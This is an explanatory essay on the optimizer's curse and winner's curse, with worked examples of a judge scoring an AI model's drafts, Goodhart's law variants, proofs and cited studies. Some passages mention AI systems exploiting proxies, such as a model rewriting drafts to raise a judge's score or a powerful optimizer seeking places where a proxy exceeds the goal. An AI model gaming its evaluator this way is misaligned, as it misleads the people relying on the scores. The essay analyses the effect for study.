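# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse: what picking the highest score from a few candidates does

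## What it means to pick the highest-scoring option

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when someone estimates the value of several options, with some error in each estimate, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high on average, even if the person's estimates in general run neither high nor low. Auction theorists study a closely related effect, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the object's value. The pattern occurs in oil exploration, capital budgeting, hiring and medical research, and also when a person asks an AI system for several answers and keeps the one that looks best.

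### Four drafts and a judge

Suppose an editor asks a language model for four drafts of the same article. Each draft has a *true value* (μ), which is how good it really is by the editor's standard, such as usefulness to readers. The true values of this model's drafts follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation, or *spread* (s), of 10 points. About two in three drafts have true values between 40 and 60.

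The editor cannot see the drafts' true values, so a judge reads each draft and gives it a *score* (V), and the editor keeps the draft with the highest score. The arithmetic is the same whether the judge is a colleague, a second AI model or a marking scheme. Each score equals the draft's true value plus an error. The errors on different drafts are independent, and their standard deviation, the *noise* (e), is also 10. The judge is *unbiased*, meaning that the errors average zero for each draft before any selection. If the judge scored one draft afresh a thousand times, the average score would be very close to the draft's true value.

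Scores therefore vary more than the drafts' true values do. The two variances add up to 10² + 10² = 200, which gives the scores a standard deviation of about 14. The share of the variance that comes from true values rather than the judge's errors, s²/(s² + e²), is the *reliability* (r) of the scores, here 0.5. If the judge scored many such drafts twice, with independent errors each time, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.5.

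One invented batch of four might look like this:

| Draft | True value | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | −6 | 55 |
| B | 54 | +12 | 66 |
| C | 47 | +3 | 50 |
| D | 38 | −4 | 34 |

The editor sees only the last column and keeps B, whose score is 12 points above its true value. Draft A's true value is 7 points higher than B's. In other batches, the winning draft's score can be below its true value, and the top scorer can be the best of the four.

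In AI, generating n outputs (here four) and keeping the one with the highest score is called *best-of-n*. "Best" means best according to the judge. The judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for true value, as are star ratings, exam marks, test-suite results and revenue forecasts. The score in the example is about as harmless as a proxy can be, because its errors are purely random. A judge that favored long drafts would err in a predictable direction, and a writer who knew this could exploit it.

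### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives the example of a regulator that requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3% under some exact definition. Accountants will rearrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the reserve figure will become a much poorer guide to a bank's stability.

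Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that at least four mechanisms produce failures of this kind. Garrabrant first published the list alone, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced a more detailed version written with David Manheim.

The four drafts illustrate *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. An editor who selects for a high score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error.

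Selection can also reach a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were designed to measure. A judge trained on ordinary articles might similarly misjudge a forty-page draft.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks the proxy's link with the goal. For example, a teacher who raises the marks in the grade book changes the measure without teaching the students anything.

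The *adversarial* variant requires another party with different aims. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "supposed" story behind the term "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, gives an office example in which a company rewards programmers for lines of code, and one of them writes a script that generates lines that do nothing.

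Noise alone can produce only the regressional variant. Extremal failures need a relation that changes from one region to another, causal failures need an intervention, and adversarial failures need an agent whose goals differ from the chooser's. The four-draft example has none of these. The judge's average error is the same at every level of quality, the editor selects among finished drafts without altering them, and the model that wrote them had no information about the judge. The regressional variant still occurs under these conditions, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental and write that "it cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. A better judge would be less noisy, but any imperfect judge would still have some noise.

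Real cases often mix the variants, and the mix depends on what the chooser does. An editor who picks one of four existing drafts is only selecting. If the editor instead shows the judge's scores to the model and asks for a rewrite that scores higher, the causal variant can also occur, because the model can now change whatever the judge rewards, whether or not it is useful.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's list, objects that the regressional variant does not feel like something Goodhart's original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart discussed. The objection has some force, because they define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and that relationship holds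 for the four drafts. At every level, a higher score still points to a better draft on average, but the editor can no longer treat the highest score as an accurate estimate of that draft's quality.

### Where the names come from

Oil companies met the problem early. The article *bidding science saved*, in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, recounts how the Atlantic Refining Company won virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for help. Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, who worked on the problem there, published "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations" in 1971, where the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared. They argued that when several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the company that wins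 it tends to have estimated too high.

The term "winner's curse" has long been ambiguous. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguished two versions. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, so the company loses money. In the second, milder version, the tract is worth less than the company's experts estimated, so the company is disappointed but may still make a profit. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, reserve the term for bidders who lose money because they fail to allow for what winning implies about their estimate. They complain that many economists, especially theorists, apply it to the downward adjustment that a fully rational bidder makes. Statisticians often use it more loosely, for any estimate that looks too good because someone chose it for being high.

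Thaler's milder version is closest to the editor's problem, although in an oil auction several companies estimate one object, whereas the judge estimates four. A comment under *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, mentions that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure.

The same idea appeared in corporate finance in 1974, when Keith Brown published a two-page note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. In Thaler's summary, Brown argued that if a firm considers many projects and selects only a few, the revenues of those few will tend to fall below the projections, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which 80% of respondents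 felt that revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Some 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional, and 36% attributed it to inexperience. Both causes may well be common, but selection would produce some shortfall among adopted projects even if every forecaster were honest and skilled.

Decision-makers systematically find that outcomes are worse than they expected. J. Richard Harrison and James March, writing on organizations in 1984, called this *postdecision surprise* and showed that it follows from great uncertainty, many alternatives, or both. Thaler applies the idea to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

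Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper addressed to decision analysts, who estimate the value of alternatives and rank them. They argued that an analyst's clients should expect disappointment on average because of the selection, not because of "any inherent bias in the estimates themselves". They suspected that the effect made decision-makers sceptical of analysis, since results kept falling short of what the analysts had promised. They also thought that their own profession understood it poorly. The paper cites Brown's note, the oil-lease paper, and Harrison and March. Another reader of Gelman's blog described the bias as "somewhat surprising even to statisticians not familiar with the problem", and reported seeing it constantly in early-stage medical research, where researchers use small samples to decide which treatments go forward.

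By 2009 the term had reached AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covered it in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in a passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, later combined it with Goodhart's law and called the result "Goodhart's Curse". He claimed that a powerful system optimizing a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true goal, including those where people defined the proxy wrongly. This claim goes well beyond the case of a noisy judge scoring four drafts. Garrabrant's list of mechanisms began as an attempt to break Yudkowsky's idea into parts. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* separated the effect of noise from the effects of extreme values and of adversaries, and the causal variant came later.

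### Inflated scores and poor choices

The editor's choice of draft B had two separate problems. First, B's score was 12 points higher than its true value. The chosen option's score minus its true value is called the *overstatement*. Second, B's true value was 7 points lower than A's. The true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one is called the *regret*.

Overstatement and regret can each occur without the other. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an illustration from Smith and Winkler in which three alternatives all have a true value of zero. All three choices are equally good, so regret is zero, but the highest of the three noisy estimates will usually be above zero. Conversely, if a harsh judge scored every draft 12 points lower, Draft B would score 54, its true value, and the overstatement would vanish. The ranking would stay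 the same, so the editor would still keep B and the regret would still be 7.

Reducing one gap may therefore leave the other unchanged. If the editor paid for a careful second reading of B alone, the new score would probably be much closer to 54, but A would still be in the reject pile. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for randomized experiments that compare several treatments. Finding the best treatment addresses regret, but the people who adopt it also need an accurate estimate of its effect to justify the decision and set expectations. The best statistical correction depends on which of the two they want.

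Research on Goodhart's law makes a similar distinction. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes attempts to distinguish cases in which optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal from cases in which it does harm. An inflated score is not enough to tell which case applies, so anyone who keeps the top scorer from a handful of options needs to find out both how inflated its score is and whether it is still a good choice.

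## Why the highest of several unbiased scores is too high

How much the top score is inflated depends on the noise, the number of options and how far apart their true values are. But if each score is unbiased, the average overstatement cannot be negative. Smith and Winkler proved this in 2006 without assuming normal distributions. Their result holds even if the errors are correlated or some scores are noisier than others.

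### The proof

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose that option b is truly the best and that option w, the winner, has the highest score. They may be the same option.

1. The chooser picked w for its score, so w's score is at least as high as b's: V_w ≥ V_b.
2. No option is truly better than b, so w's true value is at most equal to b's: μ_w ≤ μ_b.
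3. Subtracting the true values from the scores gives V_w − μ_w ≥ V_b − μ_b.
4. The right-hand side is the error in b's score, which averages zero because the score is unbiased. The left-hand side is the overstatement, so it must average zero or more.

In the invented batch of four drafts, w is draft B, with an overstatement of 12, and b is draft A, with an error of −6. If the judge scored the same drafts again, A's error might be +9, and the winner's overstatement would then be at least 9. The winner's overstatement is at least as large as A's error in every round, and A's errors average zero over many rounds, so the average overstatement cannot be below zero.

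The fourth step works for b because the true values alone determine which option is best. The errors help determine which option wins, so the winner's error may not average zero.

The average overstatement is exactly zero only if no other option ever outscores the best one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, instead gives the condition that you are certain to pick the best option. That condition is not enough when several options tie for best. An editor with three equally good drafts is certain to pick a best one, but the top score will still be too high on average. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so any draft can outscore any other, and the average overstatement is always above zero, though it may be tiny.

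*Valuing Winners* instead uses Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages. Applied to a maximum, it implies that the highest score is, on average, at least as high as the best option's true value. Overstatement, by contrast, is the top score minus the winner's true value. In the invented batch, B's score of 66 is 5 points above the true value of A, the best option, and 12 points above B's own. The 7-point difference is the regret. In every batch, the overstatement equals the top score's excess over the best true value, plus the regret.

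Smith and Winkler describe a true value as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, whereas the actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study. An investment's true value is still an expected value, so the investment may return far more or far less. Luck after the decision makes individual outcomes less predictable, but it averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected disappointment.

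### Three equally good options

The proof shows the direction of the bias but not its size. To illustrate the size, Smith and Winkler used their three options, each worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors in the scores and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is below zero only if all three scores are, which happens one time in eight. The average highest score is 0.85.

The same multiple applies to any amount of noise and any shared true value. If three drafts all had a true value of 50 and the judge's noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would average 58.5.

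The result is consistent with the rule of probability that the averages within separate cases must combine to give the overall average, although it puzzled a reader of Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* because it seemed to break that rule. On average, the top score of the three options is too high by 0.85, the bottom score is too low by 0.85, and the middle score is right. Each option finishes in each position a third of the time, so its errors still average zero. The chosen score is too high by 0.85 on average because the chooser always takes the top one.

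For n equally good options, the average overstatement is the noise multiplied by the expected maximum (c_n), the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest draw becomes:

c_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 draws all fall below x. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can be the largest. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the integral has a closed-form solution for up to five draws, and more than five generally require numerical integration.

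| Options (n) | Expected maximum (c_n) | Average increase per added option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.007 |

The first few options add the most to the overstatement. Four options produce about 40% of the overstatement that a hundred would, and it takes about 32 options to produce twice as much as four do. Keeping the list short therefore doesn't avoid the problem, unless the list has only one option.

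A common shortcut, √(2 ln n), gives too high a value for short lists. For four options it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a study of AI systems that rewrite their own instructions.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is twice c_n. If four drafts were equally good and the judge's noise were 10, the top and bottom scores would typically be about 21 points apart. An editor who saw that gap might well conclude that the judge had found one good draft and one bad one.

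The bias also remains after averaging over many decisions. In his post, Gelman considers a decision tree in which an analyst picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs to value the whole plan. A hospital might do this when choosing between two treatments for each type of patient. Averaging over a hundred types would largely cancel ordinary random errors but not the overstatement, which is positive on average for every type. If the two treatments were equally good for every type and their estimates had independent errors, the plan's estimated value would be too high by about 0.56 noise units on average, however many types there were. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, working independently of Smith and Winkler, published a paper on this problem in 2007.

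Q-learning, in which a program learns the values of actions by trial and error, has a similar problem. Each update uses the highest of the estimated values of the possible next actions. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains, the updated estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the earlier estimates were all unbiased.

### When the options differ in quality

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that options with identical true values are "a corner case". Smith and Winkler call equal values in a sense the worst case, because even perfect scores would be the same for every option. So they also examined three options with evenly spaced true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a noise of 1.

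The overstatements printed in the 2006 paper for this case are wrong, though its probabilities of choosing the best option are correct. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and thanked Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants for noticing it. Ben-Haim's 2019 lecture notes still reproduce the original page.

| Separation (Δ) | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
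|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper originally suggested. If the judge's noise is 10 points, a separation of 1.0 means three drafts with true values of, say, 40, 50 and 60. The editor will choose the best draft 73% of the time, and the winning score will still be 5.4 points too high on average.

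The wrong figures appear to measure how far the top score exceeds the best option's true value, instead of the chosen option's true value. The identity in *Valuing Winners* implies that the two measures should differ by the average regret. At a separation of 1.0 the average regret is about 0.32, which is the difference between the correct figure, 0.54, and the wrong one, 0.22. Anyone relying on the 2006 figures would therefore miss the part of the disappointment that comes from sometimes choosing the wrong option.

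The bias shrinks as the separation grows because the best option wins more often regardless of its error. At a separation of 3.0 it wins 98% of the time, so its winning scores are almost the same as all its scores, which are unbiased. At 1.0 it still loses about a quarter of the time. The middle option can beat it only if the middle option's error is more favorable than the best option's by at least 1, so the middle option's winning scores tend to be much too high.

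### How much of the winner's lead is real

An editor usually does not know how far apart the drafts' true values are, so it is more realistic to let those values vary from batch to batch. They do in the four-draft example, where the spread (s) and the noise (e) are both 10 points and the average draft is worth 50.

The standard deviation of the scores is √(s² + e²), or about 14.1 points. The highest of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations, or 14.6 points, above the mean, so the expected top score is about 64.6.

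Part of this lead reflects real quality. The covariance between true values and scores is s², and the variance of the scores is s² + e², so each additional point of score goes with r = s²/(s² + e²) additional points of true value on average, where r is the reliability. Here r is 0.5, so drafts that score 64.6 have an average true value of 50 plus half of 14.6, or 57.3. Some of these drafts are excellent, but more are moderately good drafts with a favorable error, because moderately good drafts are more common.

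The fact that a draft beat three others does not change this estimate. All the drafts and errors are independent, so once the editor knows a draft's score, the other scores reveal nothing more about its true value. The winner's expected lead over the average therefore divides as follows:

- lead in score: c_n √(s² + e²)
- real gain: r · c_n √(s² + e²)
- overstatement: (1 − r) · c_n √(s² + e²)

For the four drafts, the real gain is 7.3 points and the overstatement is also 7.3. Choosing by score is worthwhile, since a randomly chosen draft would have an average true value of only 50, but the improvement is half as large as the top score's lead. With 16 drafts, the expected top score would be 75.0 and that draft's expected true value would be 62.5. The gain and the overstatement would each grow to 12.5 points, because the number of drafts affects the size of the lead but not how it divides.

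Animal breeders have long used the same rule, which Hu and Tang note is the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Here S is the selected parents' lead over the average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the improvement in the next generation. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yields, the daughters will give more milk than average, but their lead will be smaller than their mothers' was.

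The quality of the judge changes the division a great deal. The figures below are for four drafts with a spread of 10:

| Judge's noise | Reliability | Expected top score | Its expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 64.6 | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 73.0 | 54.6 | 18.4 |

The noisiest judge gives the highest winning score but picks the worst draft. A high winning score is therefore poor evidence that a judge chooses well, unless the editor also knows how noisy the judge is.

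More variation in true quality reduces the overstatement. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* observed that the curse matters less when the true payoffs vary more, just as it does when the estimates are more accurate. By the formula, if the noise stays at 10 and the spread in true quality doubles to 20, the overstatement for four drafts falls from 7.3 points to 4.6. If the drafts are all equally good, the spread is zero and the overstatement rises to 10.3 points.

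Hu and Tang checked this division on language models. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of the instruction it was using for a task, and the researchers scored every version on 600 test items. They then used the score on a small part of those items as the visible score and the score on the rest as a stand-in for true value, and did this for 200 different splits. When the visible score came from 16 items, the winner's lead over the average version on the other items was between 1% and 51% of its visible lead, depending on the model and task, so in the worst setting almost all of the visible lead was error.

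The normal model predicted the real share of the lead well. Across nine settings and visible sets of 8 to 256 items, its average error was 0.064, on a scale where 0 means none of the lead is real and 1 means all of it is. It tended to overestimate this share when extreme values were common, because a few disastrous rewrites increased the spread without making the good ones easier to tell apart. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the one they had observed, the average error fell to 0.034. They took the inputs from the same runs, so the test supports the formula but does not show that anyone could have forecast the result.

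### Errors that all the options share

So far, the errors on different drafts have been independent. Suppose instead that the judge, in a generous mood, adds 8 points to every draft's score in the invented batch. The ranking stays the same, as it did when the harsh judge deducted 12 points, so draft B still wins, but its overstatement rises from 12 points to 20.

On another day the judge might be in a bad mood and take 8 points off every draft, which would reduce the overstatement to 4. If the moods average out to zero, they add nothing to the average overstatement, but they make any one day's score less trustworthy. If the judge is always generous, the scores are biased before any selection, and all of that bias carries over to the winner's score.

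Smith and Winkler expected shared errors to be common in practice. A company comparing several strategies for one research project may use the same estimate of the chance of technical success for all of them. Alternative plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds.

They illustrated the effect with two equally good options, each of which the analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by a fixed amount, say $1 million. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the value by $500,000 on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. If the errors always go in opposite directions, one estimate is always too high and the analyst always picks it, so the average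 overstatement is the full $1 million.

For a given amount of total noise, selection therefore works better when the options share more of it. Suppose that half the variance in the judge's errors comes from mood and half from errors specific to each draft. Only the draft-specific errors affect the ranking. The expected top score of the four drafts falls from 64.6 to 62.6, while the expected true value of the chosen draft rises from 57.3 to 58.4. The average overstatement drops to 4.2 points, although the judge's mood still moves all four scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of about 7 points.

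An even split like this is realistic in at least one setting, where Hu and Tang measured each rewritten instruction by its improvement over the current one on the same test items. If the current instruction happened to do badly on those items, every rewrite looked better than it was. Errors specific to one rewrite made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance, and the rest was shared.

Shared errors matter most when the chooser can decline all the options. If a company overestimates a project's chance of technical success, it may correctly identify the best strategy for a project it should have dropped. Comparing the strategies won't reveal the mistake, because a shared error leaves the gaps between their scores unchanged. The company needs an outside reference, such as the success rate of similar past projects. An editor could likewise include an old article of known quality among the drafts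 and see how the judge scores it.

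## When selection gives a worse choice and not only an inflated score

An inflated score may disappoint the editor without making the choice any worse, because regret depends only on which option someone picks. In *Valuing Winners*, Ron Berman, Walter Zhang and Hangcheng Zhao call the overstatement the "selective" winner's curse, and the top score's excess over the best option's true value the "global" winner's curse. With w for the winner and b for the best option, the two differ by the regret:

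(V_w − μ_w) − (V_w − μ_b) = μ_b − μ_w

For the editor's four drafts, with a noise of 10, the top score overstated the chosen draft's true value by an average of 7.3 points. The expected top score is 64.6, which is 4.3 points above the best draft's expected true value of 60.3. The remaining 3.0 points are the expected regret, the average amount by which the chosen draft's true value falls short of the best draft's.

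Overstatement can still cause a bad decision if the chooser compares the winner with something that was not scored the same way. *Valuing Winners* describes "champion-challenger" experiments, in which a firm tests new versions of a product against one it already uses and knows well. Suppose the editor already has an article with a known true value of 60. A new draft that scores 64.6 looks like an improvement, but its expected true value is only 57.3. The highest scorer is still the right one of the four new drafts to consider, but the editor should replace the article only if that draft scores above 70.

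### When every score is equally noisy

If true values and errors are normally distributed and every score has the same noise, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The top scorer is then the best bet, though it often won't be the best draft. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with the observation that if two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, and you can see only one of them, picking the highest visible value is the best way to get a high hidden value, and will probably get a very high one.

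More candidates also improve the choice, as the averages for the editor's drafts show:

| Drafts | True value of the chosen draft | True value of the best draft | Regret | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 67.7 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 7.3 | 17.7 |

Regret grows with the number of drafts because the best draft improves faster than the chosen one. In this model the average regret is s · c_n · (1 − √r), where s is the spread, c_n the expected maximum and r the reliability. Rising regret is no reason to ask for fewer drafts. An editor with only one draft has zero regret, but choosing from a hundred gives the editor an article worth 17.7 points more.

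### A system that only ranks

Some critics doubt that the optimizer's curse matters for AI safety. They imagine a system that can usually identify the better of two options but doesn't estimate how good either one is, so its results can't fall short of an estimate. A second system gives every option a score, and its scores put the options in the same order. Both systems make the same choices and get the same results, but only the scoring system suffers from the curse.

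This objection is correct about overstatement. The definition of regret does not include scores, so removing the scores while keeping the order does not change what the chooser receives.

Some reply that something like the curse probably affects pure rankings too, though they concede that they know of no formal proof. Regret certainly affects rankings. A system that ranked draft B above draft A would lose the same 7 points as the editor did. With equal noise, though, this loss comes only from imperfect information, and the system could not reduce it by picking a lower-ranked draft.

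Defenders of the curse's importance also say that a chooser needs estimates to check whether an option is good enough. This is true when the chooser can refuse all the options, as the editor with the old article can. A system that only ranks could handle that case if its ranking included the old article, but it would then be comparing an article whose quality is well known with drafts whose quality is uncertain, so the scores would no longer be equally noisy.

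Finally, they argue that errors compound over repeated choices. This can happen when a program calculates other estimates from its inflated ones, as Q-learning does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) notes that overestimating every value by the same amount might do no harm, but that in practice the errors differ between situations and actions. The program then passes on wrong information about which situations are better. Reducing the overestimation improved the program's choices.

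Suppose a program can enter room A, with one action worth 60, or room B, with four actions worth 55 each. Its estimates of all five actions have a noise of 10. If it values each room by the highest estimate there, its estimated value averages 60 for room A and 65.3 for room B. The program will choose room B about two times in three and lose 5 points each time it does. Here the overstatement itself causes the loss, because room B has more chances to produce a lucky estimate.

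The critics' thought experiment also assumes that the top-ranked option is the best bet. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the ranking can be misleading whether or not anyone sees the numbers.

### When some scores are much noisier

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, five possible actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have $2 of noise. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have $100 of noise. All ten estimates are unbiased.

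The highest estimate among the five good actions is usually about $12. Each bad action's estimate falls below that about 63% of the time, so all five do about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). A bad action therefore has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Always choosing the highest estimate yields about −$17 on average, even though that estimate averages about $99. Choosing at random yields about −$5.

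Alex Turner, an AI researcher, gives a milder example on the website TurnTrout. A raffle winner can choose between a book worth 10, whose estimate has a noise of 1, and widgets worth 1 each, whose estimates have a noise of 4. The more widgets there are, the more likely the winner is to choose one and lose 9 units of value.

| Widgets beside the book | Chance that a widget wins | Expected value, highest estimate | Expected value, random pick |
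|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 13% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 68% | 3.8 | 1.1 |

A raffle winner who takes the prize with the highest estimated value is more likely to get the best one, the book, when the list is short. With three widgets on the list, the book nearly always has the highest estimate. With a hundred it usually doesn't, though choosing by the highest estimate is still better than choosing at random.

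Shortening Yudkowsky's list helps much less:

| Actions on the list | Chance that a bad one wins | Expected value, highest estimate | Expected value, random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 38% | −$1.5 | −$5 |
| 2 good, 2 bad | 61% | −$8.4 | −$5 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 90% | −$17.1 | −$5 |

With only four actions, the chooser already does worse than someone who picks at random.

The two examples differ in how large the gap in true value is compared with the noise. A widget can beat the book only if its error exceeds the book's by at least 9. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 4.1, so this takes a difference of about 2.2 standard deviations, which is rare for any one widget but more likely to happen at least once in a long list. In Yudkowsky's example, a bad action has to make up $30 and the standard deviation is about $100, so 0.3 standard deviations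 is enough, which will often happen even with only one bad action.

The short list is safe only if each noisy option is individually unlikely to win. An editor with three conventional drafts and one in an unfamiliar style should therefore consider how erratic the judge is on that style before trusting a high score for that draft. A judge with little experience of a style may well make larger errors on it. If the editor knew how noisy each draft's score was, they could pull the noisier scores more strongly toward an average before comparing the drafts.

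### Equally good groups with unequal noise

In both examples the noisy options are also the bad ones, but selection can go wrong even when they aren't. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision-maker who chooses among many candidates from two groups. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, and every estimate is unbiased, but the estimates are noisier for one group. For instance, recruiters may judge applicants from their own country's schools more accurately than applicants from abroad.

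If the decision-maker selects fewer than half of the candidates by taking the highest estimates, the noisier group gets more than its share of the places. If the decision-maker selects more than half, the noisier group gets less than its share, because large negative errors matter more. Emelianov and colleagues proved that, in both cases, selecting the same proportion from each group raises the average true quality of those selected.

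Suppose that a publisher receives a very large number of drafts with an average true value of 50 and a spread of 10. A careful reader scores half of them with a noise of 5, and a hasty reader scores the rest with a noise of 20. If the publisher keeps the 10% with the highest scores, about 86% of the kept drafts will come from the hasty reader's pile, and the average true value of all the kept drafts will be 58.6. If the publisher instead keeps the top 10% of each pile, the average will be 61.8, even though this means rejecting some of the hasty reader's drafts that scored higher than drafts kept from the careful reader's pile.

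The proof assumes that the two groups are equally good on average and that the decision-maker does not adjust for the noise. The researchers say the result may not hold when the estimates are also biased.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* mentions a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu with a related conclusion. If the reliability of assessments varies enough between options, the option with the highest score can predictably be the wrong choice. An extreme score may then indicate an unreliable assessment more than an excellent option.

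### Can the top scorer be worse than a random pick?

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) examines a simpler case, in which the score is the true value plus an independent error. Selecting for a high score then cannot give a result worse than average, because raising an option's true value while leaving its error alone can only help it win. In Yudkowsky's case, selection can do worse than a random pick because the errors depend on the true values, and the actions worth −$20 have the large errors.

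A comment under the same post shows that the result can fail even when the noise depends only a little on true value. In terms of the editor's drafts, suppose the judge scores mediocre drafts, those with true values between 40 and 60, with a noise of 20 and scores all others perfectly. The judge is unbiased at every level of quality, but a draft that scores 100 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because true values of 100 are so rare. Its expected true value is about 53. A draft that scores 65 has an expected true value of about 59, so it is the better choice.

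Even when a judge's errors are independent of quality, more candidates can lead to a worse choice, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a judge scores drafts perfectly, except that it adds 100 points to a random 1% of drafts and subtracts 100 from another 1%. These errors average zero and are independent of quality. In a batch of four, there is only a 4% chance that any draft gets the bonus, and the expected true value of the winner is about 60. This rises to about 65 with 30 drafts but falls to about 61 with a hundred, because 63% of batches that size contain at least one draft with the bonus, and such a draft wins even if it is ordinary.

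Thomas and Kwa's main result concerns the limit of very strong selection. They compare light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, with *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls much more slowly as they get larger. If the true value and the error are both normal, an extremely high score usually comes partly from each, because a very large amount of either is so improbable. With heavy tails, it usually comes almost entirely from one of them. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, nearly all extreme scores come from extreme errors.

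*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes both cases. It considers the average true value of all options that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of true value and have lighter tails than an exponential distribution, the average also rises without limit, provided that true values have no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the average returns to what it was before any selection. It may rise first, so a modest amount of selection can still be useful.

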